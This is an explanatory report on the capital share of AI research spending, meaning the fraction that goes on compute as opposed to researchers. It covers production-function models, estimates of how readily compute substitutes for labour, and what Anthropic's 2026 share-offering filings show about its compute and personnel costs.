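# The capital share of AI research and AI's contribution to its own development

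## What the capital share of AI research is

The capital share of artificial intelligence (AI) research is the fraction of all research spending that goes on computing power, which the industry calls compute. AI research and development is the work of making AI systems better by choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and analysing results. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend their research money mainly on people and compute. Economists class the people as labour and the compute as capital.

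Economists have long used ratios of this kind to study how an economy divides its income between workers and the owners of machines. The ratio is of particular interest in AI research because companies now use compute to run AI agents as well as experiments devised by people. These agents are programs built around a language model that can write code, start an experiment and interpret the outcome with little supervision. An agent does some of the work of an employee, but its cost counts as spending on compute rather than wages. A shift of spending from wages to compute might therefore be a sign that AI has begun to do AI research. If that research then led to better AI, the process could feed on itself. But the ratio also changes for other reasons, some of them unrelated to agents.

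### How a company makes a better model

Building a language model involves many choices about the network's design, the text it will learn from and how its makers will correct it afterwards. Research is mostly the attempt to improve those choices. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages.

AI research begins with an idea, for example that a model would get better at mathematics if it were trained on more worked solutions and fewer ordinary web pages. A company usually has more ideas than it can test, so researchers also have to rank them. They then design an experiment. To test the idea about worked solutions, they would assemble two mixtures of data and write the code to train two small models that differ only in their training data. Running a small experiment may only require starting a program, but a large one has to be spread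 across many machines, and somebody has to watch for signs of failure and step in when training goes wrong. Finally, researchers analyze whether the model trained on more worked solutions did better by more than chance, and whether the gain would survive in a model a thousand times larger. The answers suggest new ideas, and the cycle starts again.

After many rounds, the company combines the changes that worked into one recipe and uses it for a full-size training run. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Mid-training continues with smaller, more carefully chosen data, and post-training uses examples and rewards to turn the model into a useful assistant or agent. Staff evaluate the model, and the company releases it. The compute then used to answer customers' requests counts as a cost of doing business rather than research.

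AI research has four inputs. The first is researchers, who here include the engineers who work with them. Chan and colleagues would exclude from the headcount anyone who builds products on top of existing models, as well as business, marketing and legal staff. The second is experiment compute, which is used to test ideas, including the many that fail. The third is training compute, which is used for the final run of a model that the company means to release. The newest input is AI agents, which run on the same kinds of chips as experiments and training and can help at any of the four stages. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *Import AI 455* that engineers and researchers are "delegating larger and larger chunks of their work to AI systems", and that the tasks they delegate are becoming more complex and more important.

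Research compute covers the whole non-human part of AI research, including experiments, training, data generation and agents. If an agent writes and launches a training script, the compute that generates the agent's text counts as agent compute. The compute the script uses counts as experiment compute, as it would if a person had launched it. When one model writes practice problems for another to learn from, that counts as data generation. Counting it as a researcher's work would be misleading, because the problems are an input to training.

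### The formula and the case for tracking it

The capital share is one of fourteen measures that Chan and colleagues propose for following the automation of AI research. They define it as

$$
\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for research and development}}{\text{total research and development spending}} \times 100
$$

where the total includes labour, compute and any other costs. The numerator is narrower than the economist's usual idea of capital. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by an economist and a podcaster, use the word for everything productive other than labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. On that definition a laboratory's desks and buildings would be capital too. The formula counts only the compute, which is where any agents would show up.

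A country's capital share is the fraction of its income that goes to capital rather than wages. According to Trammell and Patel, it has ranged from 20 to 40 per cent in the developed world. The capital share of AI research instead describes what a company buys with its research budget, and part of the money it spends on compute goes on to pay other people's wages.

The ratio is worth watching because a company should spend more on compute relative to labour as AI systems take over work that people used to do. This expectation has a long history in growth theory, where most models of very advanced automation end with labour's share of income close to zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay on that literature, gives the usual reasoning: if machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than the workers. The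 essay warns that this argument is too quick, because customers may want some goods precisely because a person made them. That objection is much weaker for AI research than for theatre or nursing, since hardly anyone would pay extra for a training script written by a person.

The capital share is also practical to report, because companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes. Tax law supplies a definition of research that would help in comparing companies. Chan and colleagues rate the figure as moderately sensitive commercially, since it shows the basic structure of a budget but not techniques. A detailed breakdown of how a company uses its compute would reveal more, and they rate that as highly sensitive. For both, they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals.

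### Labour further up the supply chain

Money spent on compute pays for chips, buildings and electricity, and so partly for the work of the people who design the chips, put up the buildings and maintain the power lines. A laboratory that dismissed every researcher could still depend on a great deal of human work that doesn't appear in its own accounts.

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, has a broader measure that includes this work. Chan and colleagues describe his network-adjusted capital share as the extent to which a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell explained that one has to look beyond how much of the last step of production machines do, to what went into those machines and into the machines that made them. By this measure, nothing has yet been completely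 automated. Even for computer and electronic products made in the United States, Trammell puts the network-adjusted capital share at around 50 per cent and says it has been very stable.

As a rough illustration, suppose a laboratory spends $40m on staff and $60m on compute, so its ordinary capital share is 60 per cent. If the figure for electronic products applied to the whole compute bill, half of the $60m would ultimately pay for labour. That would leave $30m of the $100m total as capital, for a network-adjusted share of 30 per cent. This is a simplification, because the compute bill also covers power and buildings.

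Government statisticians do this kind of calculation with better data. In *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Samuels and Senel (2026) combine tables of what each industry buys from the others with accounts of what each pays for labour and capital. This lets them trace the labour and capital behind a final product through its suppliers and its suppliers' suppliers.

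If the share reached 100 per cent, the process could keep going and make more of its own equipment with nobody working at any point in the supply chain. Trammell and Patel describe self-replicating robot factories, and add that the supply chain as a whole would have to be able to replicate itself, but no single factory would have to do so on site.

This is much harder to achieve than automating research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) distinguish machines that automate production, which can replicate themselves, from machines that automate research, which can improve themselves. An AI company could in principle automate research long before production. If agents did all of its research, its ordinary capital share would be close to 100 per cent, but its network-adjusted share would stay far lower for as long as people built the data centres. The company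 could still find better training methods with the chips it already had. The ordinary share is therefore more relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own development, while the network-adjusted share matters more for how long this could continue before it had to wait for human workers to supply more hardware.

### Why a rising share need not mean automation

The ordinary share has a serious weakness of its own, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge. It could rise because of automation, but it could equally rise because of larger training runs, a change in the price of compute, or waste. Two hypothetical companies show how misleading the figure can be.

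Two hypothetical companies each start with $40m of staff and $60m of compute, a capital share of 60 per cent. All the compute is for experiments, and neither company uses AI agents. The first company decides that its researchers need more compute and doubles its experiment compute to $120m, which raises its total budget to $160m and its capital share to 75 per cent. People still come up with every idea, write all the code and read every result. The second company keeps the same budget but moves $20m of compute from experiments to agents, which begin writing code and analysing data. It still spends $60m of its $100m on compute, so its capital share is still 60 per cent.

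The second company is automating its research and the first is not, but anyone who saw only their capital shares would conclude the opposite.

A second ratio, the assistance share, distinguishes the two cases. It is the part of research spending that pays for AI agents doing research work, rather than for experiments and training runs. It stays at zero in the first company and rises from zero to 20 per cent in the second. Chan and colleagues similarly advise reading the capital share together with a breakdown of compute by use, to separate spending on inference (running a finished model) from spending on training. They also suggest comparing the inference a company does for itself with the inference it does for customers, because a company that is merely growing will need more of both.

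If the second company's agents do well and it halves its payroll to $20m, its capital share rises to 75 per cent, the same figure the first company reached with no automation. But the agents could instead make good researchers more valuable, because each researcher can now direct much more work. If competition for those researchers pushes the payroll up to $60m, the capital share falls to 50 per cent, although AI is doing more of the research than before.

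| Company (amounts in $m) | Staff | Experiments | Agents | Capital share | Assistance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| First, after doubling experiments | 40 | 120 | 0 | 75% | 0% |
| Second, after moving compute to agents | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 20% |
| Second, if it then halves its payroll | 20 | 40 | 20 | 75% | 25% |
| Second, if pay rises by half instead | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 17% |

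The last row is more plausible than it may look. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, and think that headcount could hold steady or even grow while some activities still depend on people. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about the whole economy. If AI raises productivity enormously but labour remains a bottleneck for some goods, labour's share of income could rise. The theory that predicts a vanishing labour share is about the long-run outcome, and implies rather little about the transition.

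Changes in the price of compute can distort the capital share as much as changes in pay. If the price halved and the first company kept buying the same quantity, its compute bill would fall from $60m to $30m and its capital share from 60 to 43 per cent, even though the same people would be doing the same work on the same number of machines.

The assistance share is the better guide, but it too measures spending, which is an imperfect proxy for work. An agent left running in a useless loop all weekend raises the share, while a cheaper agent that does the same job as last year's lowers it. The share is also harder to find out, since a company may report its total spending on compute without saying how much went to agents. National statisticians have a similar difficulty. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues note that the national accounts don't list AI as a separate input, because they include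 it in older categories such as software and computing equipment.

Even a perfect figure for either share would not give the pace of research. Nearly all practical measures of automation describe what has already happened, and the link between automation and progress may be far from proportional. Chan and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that has automated almost every task but still relies on people for one, such as setting the overall direction of research. Its measures of automation would be high, but its progress might be no faster because all the other work would have to wait for the human step. If AI later took over that step, progress could speed up sharply with little change in the measures.

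The accounts can therefore settle only part of the matter. Evidence is needed on three questions: how large the two shares are at real companies and whether they are growing, whether AI makes research faster, and whether that gain compounds. The second question matters because a company can spend heavily on agents and save little time. The gain would compound if faster research produced models good enough to speed up research again, unless new improvements became harder to find at a rate that cancelled the advantage.

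## How compute and researchers combine to produce research

Company accounts show what a laboratory pays for compute and for staff. They don't show how much research each of the two brings about. To work that out, economists use a production function, an equation that gives the output of a process from the quantities of its inputs. The usual one for research comes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it reads

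$$
\frac{dA}{dt} = B\,A^{\phi}\,F(K,L)^{\lambda}
$$

Here $A$ is the stock of existing knowledge, $K$ is research compute and $L$ is researchers' labour. The left-hand side is the speed at which new knowledge arrives. $F$ combines compute and labour into research effort, and $B$ is a constant.

Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a model needs to reach a given level of capability, is a reasonable proxy for knowledge in AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

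The exponent $\phi$ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If it is below one, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easy ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which improves training only once. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If it were 0.5, doubling research effort would raise the flow of new knowledge by only 41 per cent.

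How much AI can speed up research depends heavily on $F$, because $F$ determines what happens when one input grows much faster than the other.

### Why spending can reveal what each input contributes

The simplest version of $F$ is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists have used for about a century:

$$
F(K,L) = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1
$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the output elasticity of compute. If a company increases its compute by one per cent and keeps the same staff, its research effort rises by $\alpha$ per cent. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, doubling compute alone raises research effort by 52 per cent, doubling the researchers alone raises it by 32 per cent, and doubling both raises it by 100 per cent.

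Now suppose the company pays a market price $r$ for each unit of compute and $w$ for each researcher, and wants as much research as it can get for its money. It should keep moving money between the two until the last dollar buys the same amount of research either way:

$$
\frac{\alpha F}{rK} = \frac{(1-\alpha)F}{wL}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{rK}{rK+wL} = \alpha
$$

The fraction on the right is the capital share, ignoring other costs. A company with $\alpha$ at 0.6 and a budget of $100m should therefore spend $60m on compute. If it spent $50m on each input instead, one per cent more compute would cost $0.5m and add 0.6 per cent to research effort, while one per cent more staff would cost the same and add only 0.4 per cent. It would gain by moving money into compute until it was spending $60m there.

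Cunningham and colleagues prove more generally that, for any production function with constant returns to scale (where doubling every input doubles the output), a cost-minimising company spends a share of its budget on each input equal to that input's output elasticity. Cobb-Douglas is the special case in which the elasticity never changes, so the share should stay at $\alpha$ however cheap compute becomes.

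The result also applies to AI agents. If a company spends 20 per cent of its research budget on agents, and has divided that budget well, one per cent more agents would add 0.2 per cent to its research effort. The assistance share is therefore an estimate of how much more research a company would get from running more agents. To estimate the gain from better agents, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the share by a measure of how an improvement in capability compares with an increase in quantity.

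Ho and Whitfill (2025) apply the theorem in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They guess that AI companies spend between 59 and 75 per cent of their research money on compute, and use a central figure of 67 per cent as the output elasticity of compute. With that elasticity, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute would raise research effort by about 26 per cent. The elasticity can also be used to combine growth in compute and staff into a single growth rate for research effort. Ho and Whitfill estimate that from late 2022 OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, which together imply that research effort grew roughly 3.2-fold a year.

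### When the theorem fails

All this assumes that a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the market price, which AI companies often can't do.

A chip shortage can push a company's capital share below its output elasticity of compute. Suppose a company with $\alpha$ = 0.6 wants to spend $60m of its $100m budget on compute, but its supplier has only $30m worth to sell at the list price, so it spends the other $70m on staff. Its recorded capital share is 30 per cent, but the output elasticity is still 0.6, and the company would pay far more than the list price for another chip.

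Pay is harder to interpret, because companies bid against each other for a small number of well-known researchers. High pay alone does not invalidate the theorem, since an exceptional researcher may be worth it. But if hiring one more such researcher means raising the pay of ten others to match, the hire costs the company well over the salary. The company will then hire fewer people than it otherwise would, and labour's share of spending will understate labour's contribution. If a company instead pays somebody partly to keep them away from a competitor, that part of the pay does not buy research, and the wage bill overstates what labour contributes.

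Timing also affects the capital share, because a company that expects to grow quickly has to commit to data centres before it can fill them. If it needs $60m of compute this year, spends $40m on staff and has already taken on another $40m of compute for next year's work, its capital share is 71 per cent rather than 60.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending stays informative even when companies fail to minimise costs, because it reflects what they believe each input is worth. This is a fair response to concerns about ordinary misjudgement, but it doesn't address rationing, where a company cannot buy the inputs it knows it wants. Because these distortions push the capital share in different directions, nobody can treat the reported figure as an upper or lower limit.

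### How easily one input replaces the other

Cobb-Douglas also builds in a strong assumption, which is that a company can always make up for a shortage of one input with enough of the other. A more flexible formula lets the ease of replacement vary. Economists call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES:

$$
F(K,L)=\left[\alpha K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\alpha)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}
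$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become one per cent more expensive relative to compute. The inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above one and complements if it is below one. If $\sigma$ equals one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The weight $\alpha$ equals the capital share only at the starting point, where we can choose units so that $K$ and $L$ both equal one.

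Repeating the argument about the last dollar gives the ratio of spending on capital to spending on labour:

$$
\frac{rK}{wL}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}
$$

The sign of the exponent determines whether the capital share rises or falls as compute per researcher grows. Suppose a company spends $60m on compute and $40m on staff, and the relative price of compute then falls until the company chooses to have four times as much per researcher. With $\sigma$ at 2, the exponent is one half, so the spending ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3 and the capital share rises from 60 to 75 per cent. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the exponent is minus one, so the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.375 and the capital share falls to 27 per cent. The relative price of compute would have to halve to produce this change in the first case, and fall to a sixteenth of its original level in the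 second.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share at the start | Capital share with 4 times the compute per researcher | Research effort with 4 times the compute, same staff | Research effort with unlimited compute, same staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 27% | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 2.3 times | no limit |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 2.6 times | no limit |

The ceiling in the last column applies to labour too. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and compute held fixed, an unlimited supply of researchers, human or artificial, would raise this company's research effort by only two thirds. This is why much of the argument about self-improving AI depends on $\sigma$.

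Most estimates of $\sigma$ come from other industries. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If $\sigma$ were also 0.7 in AI research, and compute and labour started with equal weights, unlimited cognitive labour could make software progress only about six times faster. The estimates Davidson had heard of range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the maximum between two and a hundred times the current speed.

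Davidson doubts that these manufacturing figures apply to AI research. Most of the studies cover only a year or so, too short for a factory to reorganise around its new workforce, and longer-run estimates tend to be higher. The studies also draw on cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many factors of ten. And they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson guesses that $\sigma$ is between about 0.83 and one, partly because it seems implausible that research speed would be capped much below thirty times its current level, given what researchers could do with unlimited help, such as stopping bad experiments early. Both this guess and the use of manufacturing figures are judgements about a situation nobody has observed.

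### What a rising capital share would show

A commenter on Davidson's essay objected that a low $\sigma$ implies AI companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became much cheaper relative to researchers. The commenter added that the formula treats compute and researchers symmetrically. If today's researchers had only a man with an abacus to do their calculations, a $\sigma$ of around 0.7 would imply that modern chips could speed up their work only about fourfold, which is absurd.

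Automation changes the weight $\alpha$, so a capital share that rises along with compute per researcher is not enough to show that compute and researchers are substitutes, as it would be if $\alpha$ stayed fixed. In the earlier case with $\sigma$ at 0.5, a fourfold rise in compute per researcher cut the capital share to 27 per cent. If new tools meanwhile raised the weight on compute from 0.6 to 0.92, the share would be about 75 per cent, the same as with $\sigma$ at 2 and no automation.

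Tadepalli gives an account of where such a change in the weights could come from. The model treats AI research as a very large number of tasks that are complements to one another. AI can do a fraction $a$ of them and people have to do the rest. Writing $X$ for the amount of work AI agents supply, measured in equivalent researchers, the most research a company can get is

$$
R=\left[a^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-a)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}
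$$

as long as $a$ is no greater than $X/(L+X)$. This has the shape of the CES formula, except that the weights now depend on how many tasks AI can do. $X$ covers only the compute that runs agents. Experiment compute isn't in the model, so the spending share it implies is closer to the assistance share than to the capital share.

Enabling agents to do more kinds of tasks can raise research output much more than adding agents. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for $\sigma$, if agents supply ten times as much work as the human staff but can do only 30 per cent of the tasks, research runs at 2.3 times the rate the staff would manage alone. If each input is paid what it adds at the margin, agents account for about 5 per cent of spending. Ten times as many agents would raise research to 2.4 times the staff-only rate and reduce the agents' share of spending to about 1 per cent. If the original number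 of agents could instead do 60 per cent of the tasks, research would rise to 5.9 times the staff-only rate and the agents' share to 31 per cent.

In this model, a rising share of spending on agents is a good sign of automation because $\sigma$ is below one, so more agents would have lowered the share. If $\sigma$ were above one, more agents would have raised the share too. An observer therefore needs some independent knowledge of either $\sigma$ or automation to infer much about the other from the share. One way around this problem is to study a period before AI could do research work.

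### Evidence from computer vision

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimates output elasticities from the published results of deep-learning research on images (deep learning means training large neural networks). It then calculates how an efficient laboratory would divide its budget between compute and researchers. This reverses the method of inferring elasticities from the spending shares in company accounts.

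Their data cover 151 models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. Some sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet benchmark, and others find objects in the pictures of the MS COCO benchmark. The researchers estimated the compute used to train each model. They measured its contribution to knowledge by how far it improved on the models that other researchers used as the standard of comparison at the time, on a scale that accounts for both accuracy and errors. Going from 98 to 99 per cent accuracy, which halves the errors, counts for about eighteen times as much as going from 50 to 51.

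Labour was the difficult input to measure, because a headcount would treat a first-year student and a famous professor as equals. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning publications to condense the authors' track records into the single number that best predicted a paper's citations and the standing of its journal. This number predicted more than 55 per cent of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as earlier citation counts.

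They then compared papers from the same year, whose authors could all draw on roughly the same stock of knowledge. Across the 136 models with the necessary data, one per cent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and one per cent more human capital with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress. The capital share of an efficient laboratory is $\beta/(\beta+\gamma)$, where $\beta$ is the elasticity of progress with respect to compute and $\gamma$ is the elasticity with respect to human capital. This share is between 29 and 44 per cent, depending on the benchmark and the exact statistical model.

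This share is high compared with other research. In a US government survey of universities, equipment and software took about 4 per cent of direct research spending overall, 14 per cent in chemistry and 15 per cent in physics, and very few fields reached 20 per cent. The comparison is slightly uneven because the estimate is of what an ideal laboratory would spend, while the survey covers what universities actually spent. Still, the gap is large, and the lower end of the statistical range was above 15 per cent for every version of the estimate.

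Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution and found values tightly grouped around one, which supported their use of Cobb-Douglas. For the tasks with the most data, the estimates were slightly above one.

They then argued that a move to more capital-intensive research would raise economic growth permanently. The number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, but the stock of capital grows with the economy, because people invest part of what they earn. If research depends more on capital, extra growth pays for extra capital, which produces more ideas and so more growth. In their model the long-run growth rate of knowledge is

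$$
g=\frac{\beta+\gamma}{1-\beta-\phi}\,n
$$

where $n$ is population growth. With the values they take from earlier studies, 0.4 for $\gamma$ and 0.5 for $\phi$, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts growth from 1.25 to 2 times the rate of population growth, and it stays there. The result holds as long as the elasticity of labour falls by no more than the elasticity of capital rises, and $\beta+\phi$ remains below one. If all American research came to resemble computer vision, they calculated, productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 per cent a year, against an average of 1.2 per cent since 1948.

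This mechanism requires the elasticity to rise. A company that only buys more chips does not change the technology of research, so it gains nothing permanent. The mechanism is also slow, because it works through saving and investment across a whole economy, and the formula gives no growth if the population stops growing.

Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their estimates. The data include only papers that reported enough detail about their training, and these may be the papers that used compute most effectively. The compute figures leave out the many trial runs before the final one, which adds noise and probably makes compute look less productive than it was. Computer vision also had unusually plentiful labelled data. The larger problem for this report is that most of the models were small enough to describe in a published paper, and companies that train the largest language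 models may work under quite different constraints.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied such companies directly, using data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2023 and 2024. The data contain fewer than thirty observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that AI did no research work before 2025, so they treated all labour as human.

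Their method uses the same reasoning about the last dollar as before, this time rearranged to isolate $\sigma$:

$$
\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)=\sigma\ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)+\text{constant}
$$

When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimising company should use more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, determines how much more. Plotting the logarithm of compute per researcher against the logarithm of the wage divided by the compute price therefore gives $\sigma$ as the slope. Whitfill and Wu also allowed each company its own constant, in case some are more productive than others.

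The slope was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. They worried, though, that raw compute might be the wrong input to count. As models get larger, a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute, so a given quantity of chips pays for fewer useful experiments. In a second version they replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest model, which they took to be proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This adds a term to the equation:

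$$
\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)=\sigma\ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)+(1-\sigma)\ln K_{\text{train}}+\text{constant}
$$

The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. In the theory, $\sigma$ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no additional research.

Both answers come from the same spending records, which show labour's share of spending falling over the period. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and an input that takes a growing share of spending as its relative price falls must be a substitute for labour. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and since their share of spending still grew, they are evidently a complement to labour that companies can't easily replace. Which answer is right depends on whether researchers need compute in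 general or experiments at the largest scale.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the exercise under several variations, with these results (standard errors in brackets):

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
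| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which overstates the consistency of the first column. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers the estimate from above one to 0.89, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out that compute and researchers are complements.

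They themselves raise a more basic objection to the raw-compute version. If that version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of $\sigma$, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. The raw-compute version also doesn't account for better algorithms getting more out of each chip. If the effective price of compute fell faster than the rental price, the true $\sigma$ would lie between one and 2.58, so compute and researchers would still be substitutes, but less strongly than the measured value suggests.

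The version with experiments has a data problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the estimate of $\sigma$. But a constant ratio also means, as they point out, that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate depends entirely on how headcount moved with relative prices. The ratio is doubtful even for 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and training compute that year on experiments and other work outside final training runs.

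Davidson also objects to the idea behind the second version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell considerably. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did. Researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments. But the number of people doing AI research grew enormously in the same period, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer near-frontier experiments.

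Both versions use headcounts that include staff who do no research. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and matching companies to the chips they rented took some guesswork. Both versions also assume that the companies were minimising costs at market prices, even though chips were sometimes scarce at the time and companies were expanding as fast as they could.

### No better estimate yet

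Work published in 2026 has not settled the matter. Tadepalli takes the value 0.61 from an earlier Epoch model of AI automation and uses a range from 0 to 0.83 to reflect the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and list no later estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to measure how labour and compute combine. The most reliable would be for a company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and see which teams make more progress. Ho and Whitfill propose a similar trial with compute budgets. Since this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

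The survey is easy to carry out, but doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to be informative. For a company with an initial capital share of 60 per cent, doubling would raise research effort by 25 per cent if $\sigma$ were 0.5 and by 36 per cent if it were 2, and few managers could tell the two apart. With ten times the researchers, the gains would be 56 per cent and about 250 per cent, a difference that would be hard to miss. A company could hardly hire that many researchers, but it could approximate the experiment by running ten times as many agents on a fixed budget of experiment compute.

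## What AI companies spend on compute and on staff

Several AI developers published their accounts in 2026, as companies must before selling shares to the public. This makes it possible to estimate the capital share at real companies instead of hypothetical ones. The estimates take some work because accountants group costs to suit investors, and those groups rarely separate research from other spending.

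### Anthropic's two largest expenses

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a public share offering, on 26 October 2026 with results for the first half of the year. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later and added third-quarter results.

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945bn in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334bn a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Personnel expenses were $3.152bn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that personnel expenses rose 486 per cent, which implies they were about $538m a year earlier.

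| Anthropic, whole company | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | 3.8 times |
| Personnel | $0.54bn | $3.15bn | 5.9 times |
| Compute as a share of the two | 81% | 74% | |

These percentages don't measure the capital share of research, because the compute line includes the cost of answering customers' requests and the personnel line includes salespeople and lawyers. Still, it is surprising that Anthropic's spending on pay grew faster than its spending on compute, which nearly quadrupled in a year.

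Hiring explains part of this. The company grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, or about 2.7-fold a year. Personnel costs grew about twice as fast, so each employee also became much more expensive. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the cost per employee at more than $100,000 a month. The accounts support this figure. Dividing the first-half total by six months and 5,300 employees gives $99,000 a month, and the smaller headcount at the time would make it higher.

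### The trouble with pay in shares

Anthropic attributed the rise in its personnel costs to a $1.9bn increase in stock-based pay and a $510m increase in cash pay, and linked both to a larger headcount. Stock must therefore have made up at least 60 per cent of its personnel costs in the first half of 2026.

Under US accounting rules, a company generally records a grant of shares at their estimated value on the day of the grant, and spreads that cost over the period the employee must work to earn them. If the company's value changes quickly, the recorded cost of hiring someone can change greatly even though the person would do the same amount of research. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists valuations of $61.5bn in March 2025 and $965bn in May 2026. Granting a new employee a hundred-thousandth of the company would have added $615,000 to its costs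 at the first valuation and $9.65m at the second.

In practice, companies grant employees smaller stakes as their valuations rise, so the effect is less extreme. The effect is reversed for people who joined early, because their shares stay in the accounts at the old price, although hiring replacements now might cost many times as much. The recorded figure therefore mixes old and new prices for the same kind of work.

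Excluding stock pay would raise compute's share of combined compute and personnel costs to at least 88 per cent in the first half of 2026. This adjusted share rose over the year if stock made up less than roughly $290m of the $538m in personnel costs in early 2025, and fell if it made up more. But excluding stock pay would also be a mistake, because employees accept shares in place of salary and the company gives up something valuable when it issues them.

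Anthropic's total operating expenses rose from $10.6bn in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5bn in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Compute and infrastructure made up $9.863bn of the third-quarter total, or 56 per cent, compared with 53 per cent in the first half. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for the loss. Anthropic had bought $5.0bn of compute under short-term contracts, at a price well above that of its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0bn of non-cash charges for matching donations.

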